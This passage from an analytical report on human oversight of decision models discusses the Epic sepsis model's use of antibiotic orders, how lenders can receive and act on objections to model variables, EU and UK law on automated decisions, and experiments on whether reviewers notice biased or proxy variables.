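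People who accept every figure in the table could still disagree about which column is best. The refitted equation's errors are similar in size for the two groups, at 3.6 and 3.9. Inker and colleagues lean towards judging it on this basis when they suggest that it may be more equitable than dropping the term. But the errors point in opposite directions, so the gap between the groups is no smaller than when the term is dropped, and it is larger than under the old equation. A doctor who thinks that missed kidney disease is the greater danger for Black patients may prefer an estimate that is too low to one that is too high. Someone who believes that medicine should not sort patients by race at all will accept some loss of accuracy to stop doing it.

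Those are disagreements about values. They are less pressing with the combined creatinine and cystatin C equation, because less accuracy is at stake.

### Antibiotic orders in the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that the model had 50 variables, including test results, vital signs and medication orders (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*).

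Doctors and researchers objected to the use of antibiotic orders as a variable in the sepsis model. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the doctor learns nothing new when the model raises its score in response. The problem resembles the one with billing codes that staff finalise only after a patient has died, but it is harder to spot because an antibiotic order is already in the record when the model runs. The order may also come hours before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who studied the model, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably encoded "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

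*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), the first large outside test, found that the model performed poorly, though the test did not isolate this problem. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model scored 0.63 (guessing would score 0.5), well below the figures Epic had reported. A smaller study looked at the timing of alerts for 226 emergency patients. One of its researchers told Healio, in *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022), that many alerts came "well after antibiotic orders" and that several patients with sepsis never triggered one.

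In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then tested the objection itself. They took 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found the first sign in each record that a doctor might suspect sepsis: an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, this order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

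| Predictions included | Score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Epic's model did no better than chance before doctors had acted. The disputed variable does not explain the whole drop, because any model has less information early in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model of their own that ignored doctors' orders, and its score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's score fell by 0.15 and the simple model's by 0.09, so a reasonable guess is that more than half of Epic's drop came from the harder task and the rest from its reliance on what doctors had done. The researchers offer the antibiotics explanation only as a hypothesis.

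Epic replied that other studies had found benefits for patients. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that the model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and that patients had received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The 44% comes from a study that compared patients before and after one rollout of the alerts. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, so if the alerts led staff to record milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if no patient had done better.

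### What Epic changed

By then Epic had already released a second version. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, based on company documents, reported that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data, had adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and had reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had begun work on the new version in February 2021. That was months before STAT reported the antibiotics problem in September 2021, so public criticism can't have been the only reason for the revision.

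A model can rely less on a variable and still include it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists "medication administration" among the inputs of version 2, which leaves open whether antibiotics are still included.

Antibiotics also remain part of the outcome that the model learns to predict. When researchers apply the new definition to hospital records, they count a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis doesn't count as a case. The model would therefore still learn, in part, to predict what doctors will do even if Epic deleted every antibiotic order from its inputs. An expert who objects to a variable should check the definition of the outcome as well as the list of inputs.

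### Tests of the second version

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two side by side on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Version 2 scored between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the system, and version 1 between 0.65 and 0.84. On predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, version 2 still scored between 0.80 and 0.90. This result matters most for the objection because it means the new model can pick out patients before their doctors have visibly reacted.

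Dutta and colleagues found much the same at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, with one exception. They recorded scores for 198,494 visits without showing them to staff, so the alerts could not have influenced treatment. Version 2 scored 0.89 overall under the definition it was trained on, and no lower when they excluded predictions made after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures. But the score fell to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first lactate test. They conclude that performance did not drop significantly before doctors recognised sepsis. That seems too generous given the fall to 0.75, although a second measure, of precision, improved.

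Neither study can show how much of the improvement came from the change to antibiotics, because version 2 is also a different type of model, uses a new definition of sepsis, and was trained by each health system in the two studies on its own patients. To isolate the effect, Epic or a hospital would have to train the same model twice on the same records, once with antibiotic orders and once without, and compare the two models' predictions before treatment.

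Staff would still face many false alarms. In the four-system study, at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients whom version 2 flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The model also gives unreliable scores in the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, and Wong and colleagues excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases for this reason. Neither study measured whether version 2 saves lives.

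Many hospitals have not switched to version 2. In August 2025, about three years after its release, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using it. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

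## Receiving, deciding and recording objections while a model is in use

Doctors who objected to the use of antibiotic orders as an input to Epic's first sepsis model could ignore its alerts, and their hospitals could stop using it, but only Epic could change its inputs. A lender may divide the same powers among its own staff. A loan officer may be able to approve an applicant the model refused but not change the model, while the data scientist who can change it never sees the applicant. The loan officer's objection has to reach the data scientist, and the lender has to decide what happens to applicants in the meantime.

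### Case review and model control

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, correct, override or stop a model in use. Case review lets someone replace the model's decision about one person, while model control lets someone change the inputs, weights or threshold for everyone, or take the model out of use.

Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a month, 200 of them from the district, and 60 of these residents score at least 7 but less than 10. All 60 are refused only because of the three-point penalty. If an officer overrides one refusal, the other 59 remain. If officers override all 60, they get the same result as deleting the district term, but they have to repeat the work every month, and any refusal they miss will stand.

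Model control can't replace case review either. An officer may know that an applicant has a signed contract for a better-paid job, which no change to the district term would account for.

Overrides can show that a model needs changing, but only if someone records the reasons and counts them. If officers keep giving the district as their reason for overriding refusals, the lender has a problem with its model. At Earnest, the lack of a written policy on overrides would have made such a pattern hard to see.

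### Recording the objection and reproducing the case

The record should identify the application, the disputed variable and the reason for the objection. The reason matters because objections to the same variable can call for different remedies. One expert might object that using an applicant's district penalises people for their neighbours' defaults, and another that the district boundaries are out of date.

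The record should also preserve what the expert saw. A post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may need to show which version of the model made the recommendation, the recommendation's confidence level, and what other information the clinician had.

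The lender then reruns the stored inputs through the stored version of the model, which should again give the refused applicant 8 points. With current data, the applicant might now have four years in the job and score 9, and the lender wouldn't know whether the data or the model caused the difference.

Staff who run a securities database at the European Central Bank follow a similar order when users report an error that an algorithm failed to flag (Mougan, Kanellos and colleagues, 2022, *Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops*). They first confirm that the algorithm missed the error, then look for similar records in the training data, the inputs that contributed most to the algorithm's output, and simple rules that approximate how the algorithm works.

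Once the lender has reproduced the score, it can test whether the refusal depended on the district, directly or through inputs such as commute distance. If it did not, the lender should send the expert the result and keep a copy in case someone else raises the same objection.

### Interim measures

Changing a model can take weeks, and applications keep arriving. The lender has several ways to handle them:

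| Measure | The refused applicant | Other applicants | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Gets the loan | Residents still lose three points | Helps only people whose cases someone notices |
| Manual review of residents who score from 7 to below 10 | An officer decides | Officers decide about 60 cases a month | Officers may disagree with one another |
| Temporary rule that gives residents three points back | Gets the loan | The same 60 or so residents get loans | Costly if the objection proves wrong |
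| Suspension of the model | An officer decides | Officers decide all 1,000 cases | Slow, and officers may make worse decisions |

The choice depends on how strong the objection is and how much harm each mistake would do. If the law clearly forbids the variable, the lender can't go on refusing people because of it while a committee deliberates. If the objection is plausible but untested, manual review limits the harm from either mistake. The lender can delay only the refusals that may depend on the district and decide all other applications as usual.

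Suspending a model is more serious in a hospital, because switching off a sepsis model also stops its correct alerts. The hospital needs another way to find patients with sepsis before it switches the model off.

### Authority to change the model

The person who raises an objection often shouldn't be the one who decides it. The credit expert can judge whether a penalty for the district makes sense in lending, but may not know whether it is lawful or whether removing it would give more weight to a proxy. The reason for the objection suggests who should decide. Lawyers should be able to stop the use of an unlawful variable even if the data scientists disagree. The expert and the people who built the model should decide objections about accuracy together. The manager responsible for lending policy should decide whether to penalise residents for their neighbours' defaults.

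Organisations find this hard to arrange. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI systems, using a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm as an example. They identified assigning responsibility as one of the main points of friction. They also distinguished individual challenges from collective ones. If sixty residents complain separately, each may get an override, but a joint complaint is more likely to reach someone who can change the model.

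Experts can also influence explanations without influencing the model. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. The organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation, and some had experts check explanations before users saw them. Many took a close match between the explanation and the expert's intuition as a sign of success. But a lender can produce that match by leaving the district out of the explanation, and then the expert's check removes the evidence that the next objector would need.

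Whoever decides on an objection should have a deadline and give written reasons. Without a deadline, an objection can fail because nobody answers it. There are good reasons to reject some objections. For example, the model may use the variable only to correct another measurement, as when room temperature is used to correct a skin sensor's reading.

### Verifying the change and reopening past decisions

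If the lender deletes only the district term, it should first check that the refused applicant now scores 11, then run the old and new models on the same past applications and compare the decisions. Only residents who used to score from 7 to below 10 should get a different result. If any other decision changes, the lender has altered more than it intended. If the lender retrains the model instead, it should expect other decisions to change, because retraining can also lower non-residents' scores. It also needs to measure how much the district still influences scores through other inputs.

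Replacing the model doesn't help people the lender has already refused under the old one. The lender can find them by searching its records for residents who scored from 7 to below 10 while the penalty was in force. It shouldn't wait for them to complain, because many never learned that their address affected the decision. The US transplant network took this approach when it required hospitals to look for Black patients who had lost waiting time under the old kidney equation.

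Rerunning an old application through the new model with its original data shows whether the lender would have approved it then. Lending today also requires current data, because the applicant may have lost a job or taken a loan elsewhere. The lender can correct the old decision on file and invite the person to apply again. If the new model would have refused someone who already has a loan, the lender has no good reason to withdraw the loan, since the borrower did nothing wrong.

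After that, the lender should repeat the test of the district's influence whenever it retrains the model, and watch for new overrides with the same stated reason. Retraining could unintentionally bring the penalty back through commute distance.

### Explanations issued before the change

Letters the lender sent before the change describe a model it no longer uses. The lender told the refused applicant that five years in the job would be enough. Under the new model three years is enough, so an applicant who follows the letter will wait two years longer than necessary for a loan.

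Old advice can also understate what an applicant needs. Deleting the penalty raises residents' scores, and the lender may then raise the threshold from 10 to 11 to limit its total lending. Suppose an applicant outside the district had scored 9 and learned that one more year in the job would be enough. When this applicant returns a year later with 10 points, the lender refuses again.

Routine retraining can have the same effect. Mougan and colleagues list it as a monitoring problem, because a new version may give a different explanation for the same case, and experts who notice the inconsistency lose trust in the model. A lender can limit the harm by putting a model version and an expiry date on each letter and honouring the advice until that date. If the lender changes the model sooner, it should write to the people whose advice has changed.

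### Checking every incoming case

The procedure so far starts when an expert notices something. Mamman, Basri and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiasing on the Fly*, propose checking every case automatically. Their framework takes each application as it arrives, keeps the ordinary inputs fixed, and tries other combinations of the protected attributes, such as race, age and gender. It flags the case if

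f(z, p′) ≠ f(z, p) for at least one other combination p′

where f is the model's decision, z stands for the ordinary inputs, and p for the person's actual protected attributes. If no combination changes the decision, the model's answer stands. Otherwise, a human reviewer sees the original case, the altered versions and an explanation of the model's output, and then accepts or overrides the decision. The system records the final decision and sends it to the applicant.

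Trying combinations catches cases like that of Bob, the college applicant whose admission depended on two attributes together, but it multiplies the work. With two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups, there are 59 alternatives to each applicant's actual combination. The more of them the system tries, the more likely one is to change the decision and send the case to a reviewer.

The lending example shows how the reviewers' workload could grow. If the lender treats the district as protected, the framework flags the 60 refused residents each month. It also flags everyone outside the district who scores from 10 to below 13, because the lender would have refused them if they had lived there. If there are 200 such people, reviewers have 260 cases a month, all caused by the same term in the model. At 15 minutes each, that is 65 hours. Refusing the 200 approved people as well would help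 nobody, so reviewers have nothing useful to do in those cases.

The framework has no step for changing the model, so the same flags will recur in next month's cases. A lender could add a rule to review the model itself once a variable has been flagged a certain number of times.

A more basic limit is that the framework detects only direct influence, so it never flags an attribute that the model doesn't take as an input. Mamman and colleagues' examples include software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and they cite the journalists who reported that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS did not ask about race, so the framework would not have flagged any of its scores for the influence of race.

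The paper proposes a conceptual design and leaves building and testing the system to future work. No test appears to have been published since. A useful trial would need to measure how many cases the framework flags, how many of those decisions reviewers change, and whether the changes are right.

### Learning from experts' corrections

The European Central Bank's securities database shows what can happen when an organisation reuses its experts' corrections. The database covers about 7 million live securities, such as bonds and shares. Fixed rules flag suspicious records, and experts at national central banks either confirm the data or correct it. The system keeps a copy of the data before and after each correction. That loop was already in daily use when Mougan and colleagues used more than a million logged changes to train a model that predicts which records need correcting. They ranked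 the records by

priority = predicted probability of an error × value of the security

The new model's results on data more recent than its training data depended heavily on which tool experts had used to make corrections. Most of the logged changes came from a tool for correcting many records at once, but the model was meant for a different tool, in which experts check flagged records. The model found 76% of the errors in the amount outstanding in the full test data, but only 23% of those that experts had corrected in the second tool. It caught no errors of three of the seven types found in that tool.

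A lender that trains a model on its override log could make the same mistake. Suppose most of the log comes from one afternoon when a manager reversed 500 refusals after a data error. The model would learn to recognise that error and might miss the cases officers normally question. The log therefore has to show how and why each override happened.

A separate problem was that the ranking scored zero for two types of error, even over the first 1,000 records, although the model had detected 37% of the errors of one type and 62% of the other. Multiplying by value may be why, since it could have pushed errors in smaller securities far down the list. Putting larger securities first may be right for a central bank, but a lender that ranked objections by loan size would leave people who want small loans until last.

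These tests concerned securities and used past data, before the model was in full use. Decisions about people raise another difficulty, because a log contains only the problems that someone noticed. If no officer has ever questioned the district penalty, a model trained on the log has no examples showing that the penalty might be wrong.

### EU data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exemption must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

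In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case of the woman refused a €10-a-month phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what an explanation of such a decision must contain. The credit agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Court held that the agency must explain how it had reached the actual result, including why that result differed from the score it had sent her.

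The explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. A national court may accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, but it doesn't have to.

The requirement to make clear which data the lender used limits what it can leave out, even though the judgment doesn't settle who picks the variation. A letter that mentions only income seems to fall short of this requirement, because it doesn't tell the applicant that the lender used their address.

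The lender also cannot refuse to explain simply because its model is a trade secret. It has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

All this applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. If the lender responds to an objection by having officers review the affected cases, and the officers actually make the decisions, Article 22 may no longer apply. Applicants would then have a person decide their case but could lose their guaranteed right to an explanation of the score.

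### The EU AI Act and the 2026 postponement

The AI Act covers some of these human decisions too. It imposes duties on "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system, if the system is high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who gets public benefits. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

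In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| Provision | Subject | Annex III uses | Regulated products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Design for human oversight | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers' duties | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Explanation of individual decisions | 2 August 2026 | Not covered |

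Under Article 14, as published on activeMind.legal, the overseer must be able to, among other things, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override it in a particular case, and stop the system. None of these abilities involves changing the system's inputs.

Article 26, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. An expert's objection could be such a reason if a test confirmed it. For banks and other regulated financial institutions, following the internal governance rules of financial services law counts as meeting their duty to monitor the system.

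Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for someone to object to a variable. The lender advised the refused applicant to wait two years, and by then it could have deleted the record of the first decision.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of the output, so it can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. It doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right, and AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that it may have little practical effect alongside the GDPR. It is therefore likely to add most in cases that a person reviews.

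The postponement did not change Article 86, but people may not be able to rely on it yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify the Annex III uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Under the Omnibus, the Act will cover operators of systems already in service on that date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this also exempts operators from Article 86 if their systems don't change in this way. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

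This exemption could discourage lenders from acting on an objection. Suppose a lender is still using an old scorecard in 2028, and its expert objects to the district variable. If deleting the variable counts as a significant design change, which is open to argument, the lender would take on all the duties of the Act by deleting it but stay exempt by keeping it.

The Omnibus makes objections easier to test. To test whether the district is a proxy for ethnicity, the lender needs to know some applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as specially protected data. The AI Act previously allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, and to other AI systems, where the use is strictly necessary.

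### UK law

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which includes credit scoring. If an officer sees a score of 8 and signs the refusal without looking further, the officer's involvement would probably not be meaningful.

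The Act relaxed the general restriction on significant automated decisions but kept tighter limits on those that use specially protected data, such as health or ethnicity. When an organisation makes any significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The government can make further regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

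### The expert's position in law

These EU and UK rules give the applicant rights and the organisation duties, but they don't entitle the credit expert to an answer. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority but lets deployers organise their own staff and resources. The lender can decide whether the expert is an overseer, who may change the model, and how long an objection can wait. The oversight and explanation rules don't require the lender to test for proxies after removing a variable or to search for people it has already refused, although equality law may give it reason to do both.

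A lender could therefore let every loan officer override any refusal, and explain each decision properly, without giving anyone the authority to delete the district term from the model.

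## Whether human reviewers notice inappropriate variables

To help a refused applicant, a loan officer who is free to override any refusal must notice that the applicant's district lowered the score, judge that it should not have, and then make a better decision than the model did. Experiments show that people can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next.

### Clinicians and biased diagnoses

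The best-known test, by Jabbour and colleagues, took place in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They also saw predictions from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

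The biased models' explanations plainly showed what was wrong by highlighting irrelevant parts of the image, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm.

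Because the main outcome was the final diagnosis, the result doesn't show which step failed. Some clinicians may have ignored the highlighting. Others may have seen it and taken weak bones as a sign of general frailty, or distrusted the prediction without having a better one. They also judged written cases rather than patients they could examine.

Even when an AI's prediction helps people, an explanation of it may add little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without the AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant.

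### Words that reveal gender

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) came closer to separating the steps. In the study, 600 people recruited online read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for every correct answer. Everyone saw an AI's recommendation. One group saw only that, another also saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", and the rest also saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife".

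The highlights came from two models, but the researchers chose biographies on which the models agreed, so all the groups saw the same recommendations. Eight of the 14 recommendations were right, and the six errors all followed gender stereotypes, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors.

People noticed the gendered words and objected to them. They rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 among people who saw job-related words. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that they also overrode its recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often. Yet their decisions were no more accurate. Accuracy was 59.5% with no highlights, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Accepting every recommendation would have given 57.1%.

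Knowing that a model used gender is a reason to doubt its recommendation, but it doesn't reveal the right answer. Of the six women whom the AI labelled as teachers, three were professors. A suspicious reader who overrides two of these labels at random will, on average, correct one wrong label and make a correct one wrong. The number of correct labels stays at three, but one fewer woman professor is mistaken for a teacher.

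In the experiment, people who saw no highlights mislabelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, but only 21.9% of the men professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to about 10. Job-related highlights widened it because they gave people less reason to suspect the recommendations, which were just as stereotyped.

Whether the extra overrides were a success depends on the objection to using gender. If a rule forbids its use, a reviewer is right to override a recommendation based on it, even when the recommendation is correct. If the objection is that gender makes the AI less accurate, the overrides failed because they did not improve accuracy. Across both groups with highlights, people who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it fairest overrode 31%. In the group that saw gendered words, both correct and mistaken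 overrides increased as fairness ratings fell.

The participants had no special knowledge of academic careers, so experts might do better. But the participants could read each biography in full, including job-related words that the gendered model ignored, and this extra information did not improve their accuracy.

### A protected variable and its proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people also notice a proxy. Its 350 US participants, again recruited online, predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers added invented details to real loan records and trained models biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, with a model that penalised women's colleges. In every round of ten cases, the model predicted on-time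 repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

Just over half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how far each input had pushed the prediction towards "on time" or "late". After the first round, everyone learned that the model had failed a common fairness test, which requires the approval rate for the disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for the other group. Some of those who saw universities also learned which universities were associated with women. All participants then judged ten more applicants.

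| Comparison | Bias through gender | Bias through university |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations alone | More people saw unfairness, but decisions became less fair | No change in perceived unfairness, and decisions became less fair |
| Disclosing the bias to people without explanations | No significant change | More saw unfairness if they also learned about the colleges, but decisions did not change |
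| Disclosing the bias to people with explanations | More women approved, but no significant change in the ratio to men | More saw unfairness, and decisions became fairer |
| Explanations and disclosure, compared with neither | More saw unfairness, but decisions were no fairer | More saw unfairness, but decisions were no fairer |

People who saw the bar for gender were more likely to call the model unfair, yet they approved fewer women than people who saw no bars. The bar for university failed even to make people see the model as unfair. Participants could see that the college counted against an applicant, but some took this as information about the college's quality. One participant noticed the variable and found a reason to accept it, writing of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

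The same could happen with the district. An officer who sees "address: −3" may conclude that the area is risky, especially if nobody has explained why the variable is disputed.

Disclosing the bias seems to have undone the harm that explanations caused, without making decisions fairer than they were with neither explanations nor disclosure. After learning about the bias, one participant still reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

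Each condition had only 45 to 69 people, so the experiment could have missed modest effects. Everyone received some disclosure before the second round and had just answered a survey question about fairness between genders, so practice and the survey may explain part of the change. Accuracy is also a poor measure of decision quality here, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid late more often. Following the model's bias therefore raised measured accuracy, and the disclosures that made decisions fairer lowered it by about one percentage point.

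### Professionals in hiring and lending

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public do two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their choices had performed.

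A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI trained without those two inputs. Both AIs graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic, so professionals with the generic AI could see a plus sign beside "male" and a minus sign beside "female". The instructions also warned them that relying on that AI might lead them to discriminate.

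This should have made noticing easy, but the two AIs received similar ratings for fairness, and professionals were no more likely to follow the fair one. With either AI, they chose the applicant it most strongly recommended only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without an AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic one. One passage of the full report says only that discrimination against men fell with both AIs. It finds the reversal most clearly among male professionals. The generic AI also reduced the number of Italians chosen, mainly by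 influencing Italian professionals.

The fair AI did not stop German professionals from favouring Germans. The researchers had removed nationality from the model, but the professionals could still see it on the screen and act on it. A lender that removes the district from its model can have the same problem if its officers still see the address.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Its experiment supports this, though participants rarely followed strong recommendations, which must have diluted the AI's bias. The experiment can't show what effect the grades for each characteristic had, because every participant who had an AI saw them.

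The professionals also had little opportunity to use their skills. They saw the same six characteristics as the generic AI, and without an AI they chose no better than chance. Following the generic AI would have raised the average repayment on a loan of 100 from about 110 to 120, but this gain probably overstates the AI's value, because the researchers had trained it on the same applicants.

In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. This suggests another reason why reviewers may decide against their own judgment. An officer may think the district penalty is wrong and still apply it, because the lender chose the model and the officer sees the job as carrying out the lender's policy.

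### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to work out whether an explanation could improve a decision at all. They begin with an ideal reviewer who knows how often each outcome follows from each set of facts and always chooses the best action. With information V, this reviewer achieves on average

R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of E(u(a, s) | v) ]

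Here v is what the reviewer learns about one case, a is the action, s is the true state (such as whether the applicant will repay), and u is the value of taking that action in that state. The value of the information is R(V) minus what the reviewer would achieve without it.

An explanation is calculated from the inputs and the prediction. It therefore adds nothing for an ideal reviewer who already has both:

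R(inputs, prediction, explanation) = R(inputs, prediction)

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender €1,000, a default costs it €4,000, and 70% of applicants with a particular set of inputs would repay. Approving these applicants would lose an average of €500 each, so the ideal reviewer refuses them all. Learning that the district lowered their scores by three points doesn't change the 70%, so it doesn't change the decision.

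Suppose a fifth of these applicants have signed a contract for a better-paid job, which isn't in the model's data, and 95% of those who have would repay. Approving them earns an average of €750 each, so knowing about the contracts is worth €150 per applicant, averaged over all these applicants, while the explanation is worth nothing.

An explanation may help real reviewers make better use of facts they already have. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments to see when this happens. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. On their own, they captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text, so they had plenty to gain. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that people understood the explanation.

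In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people had missed when deciding on their own, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a two-point fall to a one-point rise.

The proof also assumes that the reviewer knows how the model's predictions relate to the inputs and outcomes. A credit expert who doesn't know whether the model uses the applicant's district can learn this from an explanation. This may change the expert's decision if u includes the wrong of refusing someone because of their address as well as the lender's profit. Explanations are therefore better suited to questions about the model than about the applicant.

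In a third test by Guo and colleagues, reviewers had to tell whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments, using a list of the internal features that most influenced its output. Three features held nearly all the useful information, yet reviewers who saw three improved their accuracy by only 2 points, and those who saw five improved by 4. The reviewers left most of the available information unused, but they were simulated by another language model, so people might do better or worse.

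### Aids for reviewers

People leave information unused partly because checking takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people choose whether to check an AI's explanation, and that they will sometimes accept its answer or ignore the AI altogether if checking is about as much work as doing the task unaided. According to a summary of the paper's five experiments in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), people relied less on wrong answers when explanations were easier to understand, and used explanations more when good performance paid more.

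Explanations that are easy to understand aren't enough, though. In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues compared explanations based on important features, on similar examples, and on both. None helped people rely on the AI more appropriately than seeing its advice alone. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI easier to interpret, but people who saw them accepted more wrong advice.

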